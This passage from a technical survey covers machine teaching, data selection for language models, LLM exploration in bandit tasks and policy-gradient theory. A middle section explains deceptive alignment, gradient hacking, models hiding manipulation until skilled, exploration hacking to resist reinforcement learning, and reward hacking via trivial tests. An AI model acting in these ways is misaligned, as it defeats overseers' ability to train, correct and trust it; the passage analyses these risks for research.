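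In three problems, the planned sequences of Lessard and colleagues took 151, 153 and 259 steps, while the greedy teacher of Liu and colleagues took 219, 241 and 310. Planning saved between 16 and 37 per cent of the steps, even though the planned routes looked roundabout. A detour can be quicker because the length of a gradient step depends on the student's current weights as well as on the example, so longer steps may be available elsewhere. Such a plan relies on the exact update rule, and would have to change if the student used momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into the next one.

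For some students, a teacher's planning makes no difference or even does harm. In *The Alignment Problem in Curriculum Learning*, Sheller and Shafto (2024) study a student who assigns probabilities to a short list of hypotheses and assumes that the teacher is choosing helpful data. They prove that if the teacher's reward is the probability the student gives to the correct hypothesis, planning infinitely far ahead leads to the same teaching as not planning at all. In simulations where the reward instead put ten times as much weight on avoiding one bad hypothesis as on approaching the right one, teachers who planned a few steps ahead got worse results than teachers who did not plan. These results do not contradict those of Lessard and colleagues, because the students follow different rules and the value of planning depends on the rule.

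### A student who knows about the teacher

A gradient learner, unlike Sheller and Shafto's student, makes no assumption about why it receives an example. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2019) shows how much such an assumption can change. The student is a bandit learner that chooses an arm to ask about, and the teacher answers 1 or 0. A *naive* teacher passes on the arm's random reward. A *planning* teacher gives the answer that will lead the student to a better arm next, so it may answer 1 for a poor arm that resembles a good one.

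In the simplest example, there are two unrelated arms, and the first is more likely to give a reward. The planning teacher answers 1 whenever the student asks about the first arm and 0 whenever it asks about the second. If the student treats these answers as ordinary rewards, it has to try both arms several times, because a single 1 could be luck and gives no information about the other arm. But a student that knows how the teacher chooses its answers needs only one question. If it asks about the second arm and receives a 0, it can conclude that the first arm is better without trying it.

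Peltola and colleagues then simulated a search among 100 words over 30 questions. A planning teacher improved the results even when the student treated its answers as ordinary rewards, and improved them further when the student modelled the teacher as planning. But a student that modelled a naive teacher as planning did much worse than one that treated the answers as ordinary rewards. A student that allowed for both kinds of teacher did almost as well as one with the correct model of its teacher. In a small trial, ten people answered yes-or-no questions to guide the system to a target word. They got better results with the student that allowed for both kinds of teacher than with one that treated their answers as ordinary rewards, and the difference was statistically significant after 12 questions.

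A plain gradient update cannot draw such conclusions, because its formula contains only the example, the current weights and the learning rate. A helpful teacher and the attacker with the fake clicks can therefore both predict the student's next step, much as an opponent can predict and exploit a mean-based learner in a repeated game. Peltola and colleagues' student updates probabilities instead of taking gradient steps, so their experiments do not show whether a model trained by gradient descent could learn to take a teacher's intentions into account.

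### Nonlinear students

When Liu and colleagues tested their first teachers on image-recognition networks, they taught only the final layers, after training the earlier ones in the ordinary way. Teaching a whole network raises a problem that teaching a linear student does not, because different weights can give the same output. In the example with the loss (1 − uv)², the weights u = 1, v = 1 and u = 2, v = ½ both give uv = 1. If the teacher's target is the first pair, a student at the second has nothing left to learn but would still be some distance from the target under the teacher's rule.

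Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Iterative Machine Teaching*, avoid this by comparing the functions that the student and the target compute. Let f be the student's function and f* the target. With the loss ½(f(x) − f*(x))², a step on the input x is

f ← f − η (f(x) − f*(x)) K(x, ·).

K is the *kernel*, a fixed function that determines how much a correction at x changes the output at other inputs. The teacher looks for the example with the steepest gradient, in practice the input where the student's output is furthest from the target. It needs the student's current outputs, but not the learning rate or the exact loss. Zhang and colleagues prove a smaller upper limit on the number of steps for this greedy teacher than for random examples. This does not guarantee that the greedy teacher is always faster, since the true number of steps may be well below either limit.

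The new rule favors the difficult examples that the rule for linear students penalizes. The two rules still agree when the loss is squared error, all inputs have length 1, all labels are correct and the learning rate is low. Difficulty and usefulness then both equal the squared prediction error, and the low learning rate gives usefulness more weight, so the example with the largest error is the best choice under both rules. The agreement no longer holds when labels are wrong. For example, a student whose weight is already at the target of 2 makes an error of 18 on the input 1 with the false label 20, although that example has zero usefulness.

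The latest extension covers transformers and other networks built on attention, in which the kernel depends on the weights and so changes during training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners*, prove that the kernel of a network with one attention layer and one head approaches a fixed kernel as training continues. On this basis they apply the greedy rule to attention networks. But the proof concerns the limit of very long training, and a teacher has to save time earlier, while the kernel is still changing. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the rule works in a full-size network.

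### Choosing training data for language models

Developers who choose which examples to train a language model on face a version of the teacher's problem. They do not know the target weights, but they can measure the model's loss L on a small set of examples from the task they care about. If the model takes a small gradient step on a candidate example z, with loss ℓ(z), then

L(θ − η∇ℓ(z)) ≈ L(θ) − η ∇L(θ)·∇ℓ(z).

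The product ∇L(θ)·∇ℓ(z) predicts how much the step will help with the task. It corresponds to the usefulness of an example, with the gradient of the task loss in place of the distance to the target. It has no term for difficulty, so it can favour steps that are too long. For the student with one weight and a learning rate of 0.1, an input of √30 is three times as useful as an input of √10, but it doubles the error, while the input of √10 removes it. The product can also overrate near-duplicates, because two almost identical examples both score highly even though the second adds less after the model has learned from the first.

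The method of Zhang, Wang and colleagues is simpler because it favours examples on which the model's current error is large and does not measure progress on a separate task. They fine-tuned three language models of about 7 billion weights each, small by current standards, on mathematics, code or conversation, with and without selection, and averaged the results over three runs. The table shows training time and scores on GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and MT-Bench (conversation), first without selection and then with it.

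| Model | Minutes | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B | 246 → 213 | 42.96 → 43.45 | 18.35 → 21.80 | 4.58 → 4.49 |
| Mistral-7B | 204 → 180 | 69.13 → 71.26 | 43.42 → 46.55 | 5.03 → 5.32 |
| Gemma-7B | 228 → 201 | 75.23 → 77.74 | 53.83 → 54.26 | 5.42 → 5.44 |

Selection shortened training by 12 to 13 per cent. With two further benchmarks included, 14 of the 15 scores rose, although some of the gains were within the variation between runs. The comparison is with ordinary fine-tuning, not with a random selection of the same size, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right examples.

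The same paper does include random selection in an experiment on images. The researchers first trained a network on a general set of images, then measured how well it classified images, divided them into objects and estimated depth. "Hard" selection follows the theory and always takes the examples with the largest errors. "Soft" selection draws examples at random but favors those with larger errors. The three kinds of selection in the table followed the same schedule.

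| Selection | Minutes | Classification | Segmentation | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all examples) | 1,234 | 92.2 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Random | 966 | 88.6 | 45.3 | 49.6 |
| Hard | 972 | 91.8 | 49.5 | 57.3 |
| Soft | 995 | 92.1 | 52.2 | 58.8 |

Hard and soft selection both beat random selection on every task, so the size of the error was a helpful guide to an example's value. Soft selection scored higher than hard selection, the strictly greedy choice, in 10 of 12 comparisons across all four schedules tested, and tied in one. Wrong labels may be part of the reason, though the paper does not test this. Another model had generated some of the labels, and a teacher that always picks the largest errors will keep returning to mislabeled examples.

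The schedule also mattered. Runs that chose new examples at fixed intervals scored highest on all three tasks, but they took 4 to 7 per cent longer than training on everything, probably because the teacher has to run the network on the candidates each time to find the errors. Selecting less often saves this time, but the teacher then relies on errors measured before the latest weight updates.

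## The view that the trained model does not stay fixed

A teacher of a gradient learner aims for a target set of weights, or for the function those weights compute. In a language model, that function can itself be a learning procedure, because the model can adapt to results listed in its prompt (*in-context learning*).

Training a language model can therefore involve two learners. Gradient descent follows a known formula, but the resulting model may learn from its input by a quite different rule, which further training can change. A theory that assumes a fixed learner may describe the optimiser correctly but fail to predict how the model explores, plans or responds to evidence.

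### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave this view its best-known form. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through sets of weights for a low loss. The network it trains need not be one, just as a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. But a network could contain a planning procedure that compares possible actions against a goal. They call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, from the Greek for "below", because another optimiser produced it.

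Their paper includes a simple model of when training would favour this. Suppose a network faces N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different response, and training has a total effort P to spend. Building a search procedure of power x into the network costs f(x), and the remaining effort goes into ready-made responses, spread over all N situations. The search procedure works at full power in every situation, so the total for each one is

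(P − f(x))/N + x.

If P is 100 and f(x) is x², the best value of x is N/2, up to a maximum of 10, where N is the number of kinds of situation. When N is 2, the best x is 1, and 99 per cent of the effort goes into ready-made responses. When N is 20, the best x is 10, and all the effort goes into search. Varied tasks therefore favour a network that works out its responses as it goes.

The formula does not account for whether gradient descent can find such a network. Hubinger and colleagues point out that local search needs a path along which performance improves more or less steadily, and that a search procedure may not help until much of it is in place. Gradient descent has the same difficulty with the loss (1 − uv)² when both weights start at zero.

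A learned optimiser's objective can also differ from the training objective. In one of the paper's examples, an agent trained in mazes where every door is red might aim for doors or for red things, and only a maze with blue doors would show which.

The paper's argument is theoretical. In 2019, its authors expected learned optimisers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. They also defined a learned optimiser by a network's internal workings, which cannot be determined from behaviour alone. Behavioural experiments can test the weaker claim that a trained model learns from its input by a rule of its own. If it does, that is enough to distinguish the model from the optimiser that trained it, whether or not the model contains a search procedure.

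### Bandit problems inside the prompt

The experiment in which GPT-4 often dropped the best arm for good was an early test of this weaker claim. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with combinations of five prompt changes. Rewards over 100 rounds are too noisy to separate good learners from bad ones in a few runs, so they also counted *suffix failures*, in which the learner never picks the best arm again after a certain round.

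In 5 of 10 runs with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 never picked the best arm in the second half of the run. The greedy algorithm failed this way in 48 per cent of its runs, and UCB in 2 per cent. But GPT-4's median reward was higher than UCB's, because in some runs it settled on the best arm very early. Over a short period, a learner that often gets stuck can have a higher median reward than one that keeps exploring.

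GPT-4 chose the arm with the highest average so far in only 52 per cent of rounds, so it was not simply running the greedy algorithm. When the prompt gave each arm's average instead of the raw list of results, this share rose to 99 per cent, and 6 out of 10 runs failed. When the prompt kept the raw list but asked for a probability for each arm, GPT-4 had no suffix failures, but it spread its choices fairly evenly and did not narrow them down to the better arms. The weights were the same under all three prompts, so how greedy a model is depends on its prompt as well as its weights.

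Even the one prompt that worked relied on an externally produced summary of each arm's results. Over 200 rounds and 40 runs, GPT-4 had suffix failures in 3 per cent of runs with the summary and in 12 per cent when it had to work from the raw list. In a problem with many more options or changing circumstances, producing a useful summary may take most of the effort.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied more closely why such failures happen. They tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights on bandit problems with 10 arms and 50 rounds. With step-by-step reasoning, the smallest model tried 40 per cent of the arms and the two larger ones tried 65 per cent, averaged over 64 problems. The models tried hardly any new arms after the first 10 rounds. Without step-by-step reasoning, all three tried only about 25 per cent of the arms.

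The smallest model also favoured arms that appeared often in its history, which the greedy algorithm does not do. When Schmied and colleagues gave it histories in which one arm appeared many times in a row, it chose the most frequent arm in up to 96 per cent of cases, regardless of the arm's reward. They suggest that this *frequency bias* comes from the first phase of training, in which a model learns to continue text. The largest model was greedy instead, and chose the most frequent arm in only 14 per cent of cases.

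In another test, the researchers asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each arm's value and act on the result. The model identified the right arm in its calculations 87 per cent of the time. In those cases, it chose that arm only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it took the best of the arms it had already tried. Schmied and colleagues use the term *knowing-doing gap* for this failure to follow a learning rule that the model can describe correctly.

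### What training does to these habits

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning on their own reasoning and choices, with the arms' payoffs as rewards. Regret fell for both. The smallest model explored less than before after 10,000 updates, but after 30,000 it tried about half of the arms, 12 percentage points more than before. Its frequency bias also weakened. When the history contained at most 10 repetitions, the share of choices going to the most frequent arm fell from 70 to 35 per cent. The paper also reports a narrower knowing-doing gap, but its main text gives no post-training figure.

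The choice of reward made a large difference. When Schmied and colleagues added a bonus of 1 for trying a new arm, the smallest model tried 70 per cent of the arms. In a separate test without further training, they made the largest model try every arm once at the start, and its regret fell almost to that of UCB. The model could evidently use information well, but did not collect enough of it unprompted.

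In *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), training appears to have had the opposite effect. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights on bandit problems of 50 rounds and tested them over 300 rounds. One version learned to imitate worked UCB calculations. The others were trained by reinforcement learning with one of three rewards: the arm's random payoff, a score based on the arm's true average, or a reward of 1 for each choice that matched UCB's. The table shows results for the larger model on five-armed problems. The last column gives the number of runs, out of 64, in which the learner never chose the best arm in the second half.

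| Learner | Average reward | Best arm chosen | Greedy choices | Best arm abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy algorithm | 1.01 | 71.7% | 98.3% | 16 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 95.4% | 3 |
| Qwen before this training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0 |
| Imitation of UCB | 1.05 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 4 |
| Rewarded by payoff | 1.01 | 79.8% | 91.7% | 3 |
| Rewarded by true average | 1.01 | 81.1% | 95.8% | 4 |
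| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 97.0% | 6 |

Training brought the model roughly level with UCB on average and made it much greedier. All four trained versions abandoned the best arm more often than the original model did, which is what Chen and colleagues mainly warn about. But the original model avoided this failure by exploring so much that it earned about a quarter less than UCB. The comparison with UCB is also weak evidence of a problem. The version that learned from payoffs failed as often as UCB, and the worst version failed only three more times in 64 runs, which could easily be chance.

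The written reasoning of the version rewarded for matching UCB provides a further clue. UCB gives an arm a bonus of

C √(log t / n),

where t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the learner has played the arm, and C is a constant. In 98 per cent of its written explanations, the trained model instead used

C √(log(n + 1) / n).

With C = 0.5, an arm played twice has a UCB bonus of 0.70 after 50 rounds and 0.84 after 300, so a neglected arm is eventually played again. Under the model's formula, the bonus stays at 0.37 however long the arm goes unplayed, so two unlucky payoffs can be enough to rule it out permanently.

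In this case, the formula matched the model's choices better than UCB did, although the knowing-doing gap is a reason for caution about what a model writes. When the choices departed from the formula, they were greedy more than 86 per cent of the time.

Chen and colleagues attribute this greedy behaviour to the reward for imitating UCB. As UCB's bonuses shrink, it picks the arm with the highest average more often, and even in the first 50 rounds it did so 83 per cent of the time. A student can therefore earn most of the reward by being greedy, and UCB's rare exploratory choices contribute little to training.

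Imitating worked calculations had a different weakness. A model trained this way on problems where every reward was 0 or 1 made systematic arithmetic errors when rewards were negative, and then often did not use its own results. It had learned a rule that worked under its training conditions rather than UCB itself.

The two studies of reinforcement learning are compatible because their models started with opposite faults. The small Gemma model tried too few arms and learned to try more, while the Qwen model spread its choices too widely and learned to concentrate them. Both results support the view that a model's way of learning comes from training and that greed is not a permanent property of language models.

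All these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and the ones the researchers trained were small, so the numbers do not describe current systems. More recently, *Semantic Bandits* (2026) argued that semantic priors, the expectations associated with words, also bias in-context exploration. Standard bandit algorithms lack this bias because they do not use the names of the arms.

### Myopic training and myopic models

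Training on immediate rewards also does not guarantee a short-sighted model. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a small test of this, in which an agent chooses to cooperate or defect in each round. Cooperating lowers its immediate reward by ½ but raises its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates receives 0 per round, compared with −½ for one that always defects. Training on immediate reward alone should produce an agent that defects.

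Plain policy gradient training did produce such agents. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains several agents side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and slightly changes their learning rates. With large populations, the agents often cooperated, although each update still used only the immediate reward. Agents that had cooperated in the previous round were receiving the benefit when the loop compared scores, so the loop tended to copy them.

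Each agent's policy was a single adjustable number, so no agent could have planned ahead. Selection among agents was enough to produce behaviour that served later rewards. A developer who trains several models, keeps those with the best long-run results and continues training from them is carrying out a similar selection process by hand.

One method failed the test even without an outer loop. *Q-learning* keeps an estimate of the reward for each action, and here it chose the action with the higher estimate except for occasional random choices. In 3 out of 5 runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because it tended to repeat its last action, it mostly saw cooperation follow cooperation, for a reward of 0, and defection follow defection, for −½. These observations did not show that defecting always gives ½ more reward in the current round. An agent that chooses greedily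 and aims only at immediate reward can therefore behave as if it cared about the future, because its tendency to repeat actions distorts its data.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy that moves the agents between copies of the environment, so that each agent's investment benefits another. This largely removed the cooperation. The remedy did not work well in a simulated news service, where an outer loop had made the recommendations more accurate but also made users' interests change faster and further. The researchers built this influence on users into the simulation, so the result shows how an outer loop can exploit it but does not measure its strength in real services.

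In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose myopic training as a safety measure against *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward in a way that its designers would not want. They are particularly concerned about hacks that take several steps. In one of their experiments, a model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. The tests earned a reward for being correct, but not for being thorough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that almost any code would pass.

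Ordinary training encourages this because it gives an early step credit for rewards that come later. Suppose that correct tests earn 1, and that the code then earns 0.6 if the tests are thorough and 1 if they are trivial. Writing thorough tests leads to a total of 1.6 and writing trivial ones to 2. MONA scores each step by

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. If the overseer gives thorough tests an approval of 0.5 and trivial tests 0, the scores become 1.5 and 1, and training favours the thorough tests. The overseer must make this judgement without seeing what the step actually leads to. Over ten training runs with each method, the MONA models earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

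Farquhar and colleagues prove, within a simple causal model of training, that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by misleading the overseer about the current step. The method can also make a model less capable, because training no longer reinforces successful strategies whose value the overseer cannot foresee. The researchers therefore did not recommend it for early 2025 systems.

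The proof concerns what training rewards, and Farquhar and colleagues do not claim that the resulting model must be short-sighted. Models trained to predict one token at a time can still write coherent paragraphs, and a model that has acquired a stable character might pursue a long-term hack that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. Farquhar and colleagues also found that multi-step reward hacking could return if approval depended on actual outcomes. The findings of Krueger and colleagues suggest it could also return if a developer chose among MONA-trained models by their long-run results, because that would again select for later rewards.

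### Models that steer their own updates

A more radical version holds that a model could influence its own training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the motive for doing so with an agent on a small grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Only the first two of five episodes are training. If the agent goes to B during training, an update changes its objective to reaching A. An agent that goes straight to B therefore reaches it only once, while an agent that goes to A twice and then to B reaches B three times.

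This is a case of deceptive alignment, so the agent must have a long-term aim, know about its training, and expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues find it unclear when long-term aims would arise, but consider them most plausible where the training setup encourages them, for instance in tasks that require planning across episodes.

In the grid example, the agent only avoids behavior that training would correct. In *gradient hacking*, a model would go further and arrange its own computation so that gradient descent changes it in a particular direction. For instance, it might perform worse whenever an update weakened its objective, so that the loss would be lowest with the objective intact.

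An obvious objection is that gradient descent also changes the weights that carry out this threat. Let v be the strength of an unwanted objective and s the strength of the threat, and suppose that the loss is

0.1v + s(1 − v)².

The first term is the loss from the objective, and the second is the penalty that the model imposes when the objective weakens. The objective's weight, v, and the penalty's weight, s, both start at 1 and cannot go below 0. The learning rate is 0.1. Without the penalty, descent would remove the objective in 100 steps. With it, v first settles near 0.95, where the two pressures balance. But the penalty now adds to the loss, so descent gradually reduces s. It reaches zero after about 1,400 steps, and v reaches zero within another 100.

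The threat therefore fails in the end, but it multiplies the time needed by about 15. If training stopped after 1,000 steps, v would still be above 0.9. In a real network, the threat might also depend on weights that support useful abilities, which would make it harder to remove. But this reply assumes that the mechanism already exists. A half-built version would not lower the loss, so gradient descent would not favor completing it, much as Wheaton argues for the traits behind deception. Gradient hacking is more plausible if a capable model devises it using general planning abilities that training has strengthened for other reasons. Even then, the model would need some way to control how its loss depends on its weights, which is much harder than controlling what it writes.

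Another objection applies to any manipulation, whether of supervisors or of the training process. Gradient descent changes a model in small steps, so its abilities should grow gradually. The model should therefore manipulate clumsily before it can do so skilfully, and fool careless supervisors before careful ones. Developers can use traps and some very careful supervisors to catch the clumsy attempts, then penalise them heavily. If clumsy manipulation scores worse than honest behaviour, gradient descent should move the model away from manipulation before it becomes skilled at it.

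The first of two main replies is that abilities can change smoothly but very fast, particularly in models that learn a lot from their input, since this learning happens between updates. The second is that a model can have an ability without using it. A model that aims at high reward might consider deceiving its supervisors, correctly judge that it would be caught, and behave well. Meanwhile, ordinary tasks such as clearing up misunderstandings would teach it more about people and make it more persuasive. It could then make its first attempt when it is already skilled enough to succeed, and developers would have had no clumsy attempts to penalise.

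This second reply depends on the model having a suitable aim and judging its own abilities accurately, neither of which follows from in-context learning alone. It also implies that, before first attempting deception, the model would go through a period of considering it and rejecting it only because it was too risky. Developers who could recognise this warning sign in the model's reasoning could act before the behaviour appeared. If they can't recognise it, good behaviour in training is weaker evidence than the objection assumes.

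Reinforcement learning gives a model a simpler way to influence its updates than controlling its own gradient. If the model never produces a certain kind of answer, on-policy training has nothing of that kind to reinforce. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that models specially trained to under-explore could resist some reinforcement learning. But exploration can also disappear during training without the model intending it, so its absence alone is not evidence of resistance.

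## Exploration: whether a gradient learner gets stuck where a greedy one does

Exploration can also disappear in learners too simple to resist training. In a two-armed bandit with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, a greedy learner can abandon the better arm after one unlucky trial, while a softmax policy always keeps some chance of returning to it. How much that chance helps depends on how fast it shrinks and how many rounds the learner has.

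### Decoys

The greedy learner of Slivkins and colleagues has a list of possible *reward functions*, each of which assigns an average reward to every arm. One of these functions is the true one. The learner picks the function that best fits its past rewards, then plays the arm with the highest average reward under that function.

Such a learner can get stuck if the list contains a *decoy*. This is a reward function whose best arm is not really the best, but which gives that arm its true average. If f* is the true function with best arm a*, and g is a decoy with best arm b, then

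g(b) = f*(b) < f*(a*).

When the decoy fits best, the learner plays b. The rewards from b then match the decoy's predictions, so they give the learner no reason to try anything else.

Suppose the two averages can be any two different multiples of 0.1, and are really 0.6 and 0.4. The function with averages 0.3 and 0.4 is a decoy, because its best arm is the second one, whose true average is also 0.4. If the learner also knows that the averages add up to 1, there is no decoy. Slivkins and colleagues call a problem *self-identifiable* if the true average of any inferior arm, together with the list, is enough to show that the arm is inferior. A problem is self-identifiable exactly when it has no decoy.

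The main theorem covers every finite list. If the problem is self-identifiable, the greedy learner's regret grows at most logarithmically, whatever data it starts with. If there is a decoy and the learner starts with one trial of each arm, it has a positive probability of playing the decoy's best arm in every later round, so its expected regret is linear.

The proof of the first half uses the *function gap* Γ, the smallest non-zero difference between an arm's true average and the average that another function on the list gives it. In the example, Γ is 0.1. Suppose the learner has played an inferior arm b roughly K/Γ² times, ignoring logarithmic factors, where K is the number of arms. The observed average of b is then very likely to be within Γ/2 of its true average. A function with a different average for b fits these trials so badly that the true function fits the whole data set better,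 so the best-fitting function must have the right average for b. Because the problem is self-identifiable, b is not the best arm under that function, so the learner does not play it.

The second half combines two unlucky events. First, the initial trial of every other arm gives a reward close to the decoy's value, such as 0.3 from the arm that averages 0.6. Second, the observed average of b stays close to its true value in all later rounds. Together, these events keep the decoy as the best fit forever. They are independent because they concern different arms, and each has a positive probability. The proof's lower bound on the probability of getting stuck can be extremely small, since it shrinks exponentially with K/Γ² (with Γ now measured from the decoy), which is 200 in the example. The real probability may be much higher, because the learner can also get stuck in ways the proof doesn't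 cover.

Slivkins and colleagues show that in a self-identifiable problem, an algorithm succeeds if it stops playing an arm once it has established the arm's average reward and that the arm is inferior. Almost any sensible method does this, so the greedy learner's success on these problems owes little to its being greedy.

Knowing how the arms are related is often not enough to remove decoys. Suppose each arm has two features, its average reward is a weighted sum of them, and the arms are the four combinations of 1 and −1. If the true weights are 0.5 and 0.2, the arm (1, 1) is best with an average of 0.7, and the arm (1, −1) averages 0.3. The weights 0.2 and −0.1 also give (1, −1) an average of 0.3, but make it the best arm. That average depends only on the difference between the two weights, which is 0.3 in both cases, so a learner that believes the wrong weights can't discover its mistake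 by trying only (1, −1).

Slivkins and colleagues prove that almost all problems of this linear kind have decoys, as do almost all problems where the rewards follow a polynomial curve or where the learner knows only that similar arms have similar rewards. They also prove a partial version of the theorem for infinite lists, where the best-fitting function may keep changing forever while its best arm stays the same.

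### Why varied contexts can help

In a *contextual* bandit problem, the learner sees some information before each choice, such as a customer's age and past purchases, and the best arm can change from round to round. Slivkins and colleagues prove that linear problems of this kind have no decoy if each arm's features vary enough to point in every direction, independently of the other arms' features.

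The variation replaces deliberate exploration because the learner's trials involve different features in different rounds, even if it follows a fixed rule for choosing arms. With two weights, the average rewards for two feature vectors that point in different directions give two equations, which determine both weights. The learner can then work out the rewards of the arms it did not choose. Tiny variations around a single context are enough in principle, but the earlier results that Slivkins and colleagues cite limit regret to roughly √T/σ, where σ is the size of the random variation, so the guarantee is weak when the contexts hardly vary.

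Variation does not help the learner estimate a weight that affects only an arm it avoids. Suppose one arm's reward depends entirely on a single weight that doesn't affect the other arms' rewards. If the weight is really 1 but the best-fitting function sets it to −1, the learner may never play that arm, and playing the others provides no evidence about the weight.

The known structure must also let a trial tell the learner about cases very different from the one tried. If the learner knows only that similar arms have similar rewards in similar contexts, a trial reveals little about distant cases, and almost all problems have decoys. In a linear problem, by contrast, each trial constrains weights that apply to every case.

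### How the softmax update slows down

The gradient bandit does not fit reward functions, so decoys do not affect it in the same way. Without a baseline, a reward R raises the drawn option's softmax score by αR(1 − π) and lowers every other option's score by αRπ, where π is each option's own probability. As one option's probability approaches 1, its 1 − π and the other options' π all approach zero, so each further reward from that option changes the policy less.

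Suppose two options start with equal scores, the learning rate is 1, and the policy happens to draw the first option four times in a row, for a reward of 1 each time. The first draw raises that option's score by 0.5 and lowers the other's by 0.5. The scores now differ by 1, so the second option's probability is 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. After the next three draws it is 0.18, 0.13 and 0.10.

The probability of the second option, q, continues to fall, and is about 1/(2t) after t draws of the first option. Let D be the difference between the scores, so that q = 1/(1 + e^D). Each draw of the first option raises D by 2q, which is about 2e^(−D) once D is large. This raises e^D by about 2, so after t draws e^D is about 2t and q is about 1/(2t).

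The sum of these probabilities over all rounds is infinite, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without bound. The policy therefore has zero probability of drawing only the first option forever. The chance that it does so is about 5 per cent over 100 rounds and 0.5 per cent over 10,000.

### The committal rate

Other policy gradient methods lack this brake. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) compares the softmax update with two methods that learn faster when they have the exact gradient. *Natural* policy gradient adjusts its steps to the geometry of the softmax function. With the exact gradient, it adds each option's reward, times the learning rate α, to that option's score. When it has only the reward R of the option it drew, it adds αR/π to that option's score. Dividing by π, the probability of drawing the option, makes the update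 correct on average. *Normalised* policy gradient scales every step to the same length.

The table continues the example with two options, a learning rate of 1 and a reward of 1 for every draw of the first option. It gives the probability of drawing the second option.

| Draws of the first option | Softmax policy gradient | Natural | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.119 | 0.196 |
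| 2 | 0.177 | 0.042 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.131 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

With the natural and normalised methods, the second option's probability falls exponentially, so its probabilities over all future rounds have a finite sum. Multiplying the chances of drawing the first option in each round shows that the natural method has about a 41 per cent chance of never drawing the second option, and the normalised method about 37 per cent. These figures would be the same if the second option paid 2.

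The *committal rate* of Mei and colleagues measures this tendency. Suppose a method only ever samples option a, and let π_t(a) be the option's probability after t samples. The committal rate is the largest κ for which

t^κ (1 − π_t(a))

stays bounded as t grows. It is 1 for the softmax update, because the remaining probability falls in proportion to 1/t. It is infinite for the natural and normalised updates, because an exponential decline beats every power of t.

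Mei and colleagues prove that a method is guaranteed to reach the best option only if its committal rate κ is at most 1 for every inferior option. The limit is 1 because the sum of 1/t^κ over all rounds t is infinite when κ is 1 and finite when κ is larger. A low committal rate is not sufficient, because a method that never updates its scores has a committal rate of zero and learns nothing.

Their main results assume that rewards are positive and contain no noise. Without noise, a greedy learner that tries each option once knows every reward exactly and always chooses correctly afterwards, so it can't get stuck on a wrong estimate. The natural policy gradient learner can still fail, because it may stop drawing an option before it has seen that option's reward.

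The ranking of the methods reverses when they have exact gradients. The natural and normalised methods then approach the best option exponentially fast, while the gap for the softmax update shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. When the methods must sample, Mei and colleagues prove that there is a trade-off. If a method commits equally fast to the best option and to some inferior one, it cannot both be certain of success and have any chance of converging faster than 1/t. (The theorem also assumes that repeatedly sampling the best option raises its probability at least as much as any other sequence of samples.)

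A method could avoid the trade-off with enough prior information about the rewards. If the best option has a reward of 1 and the next best has 0.6, a baseline of 0.8 makes the natural update raise the probability of the best option when the learner draws it and lower the probability of any other option it draws. But choosing this baseline requires a rough estimate of the best option's reward, which is what the learning is meant to provide.

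A more practical remedy is to run a fast method several times and keep the best result. If each run had an independent 40 per cent chance of failing, five runs would all fail about 1 per cent of the time. Mei and colleagues also suggest that the trade-off explains why results from TRPO and PPO, two widely used training methods related to natural policy gradient, vary so much with the random seed. They did not analyse the limits these methods place on each update, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

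### Eventual success at any learning rate

A later paper, *Small steps no more* (Mei et al., 2025), allows noisy rewards and proves that the softmax update eventually finds the best option at any constant learning rate. With probability 1, a run's chance of choosing the best option approaches 1 as the number of rounds goes to infinity. The theorem requires that rewards are bounded and that no two options have the same average reward.

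The proof first shows that the policy must draw at least two options infinitely often. Suppose it drew only one infinitely often. The probabilities of the others would then have a finite sum over all rounds. The score of the favoured option changes in proportion to 1 − π, the combined probability of the others, so its total change would also be finite. But if every score stays bounded, every option keeps at least some fixed positive probability and is drawn infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

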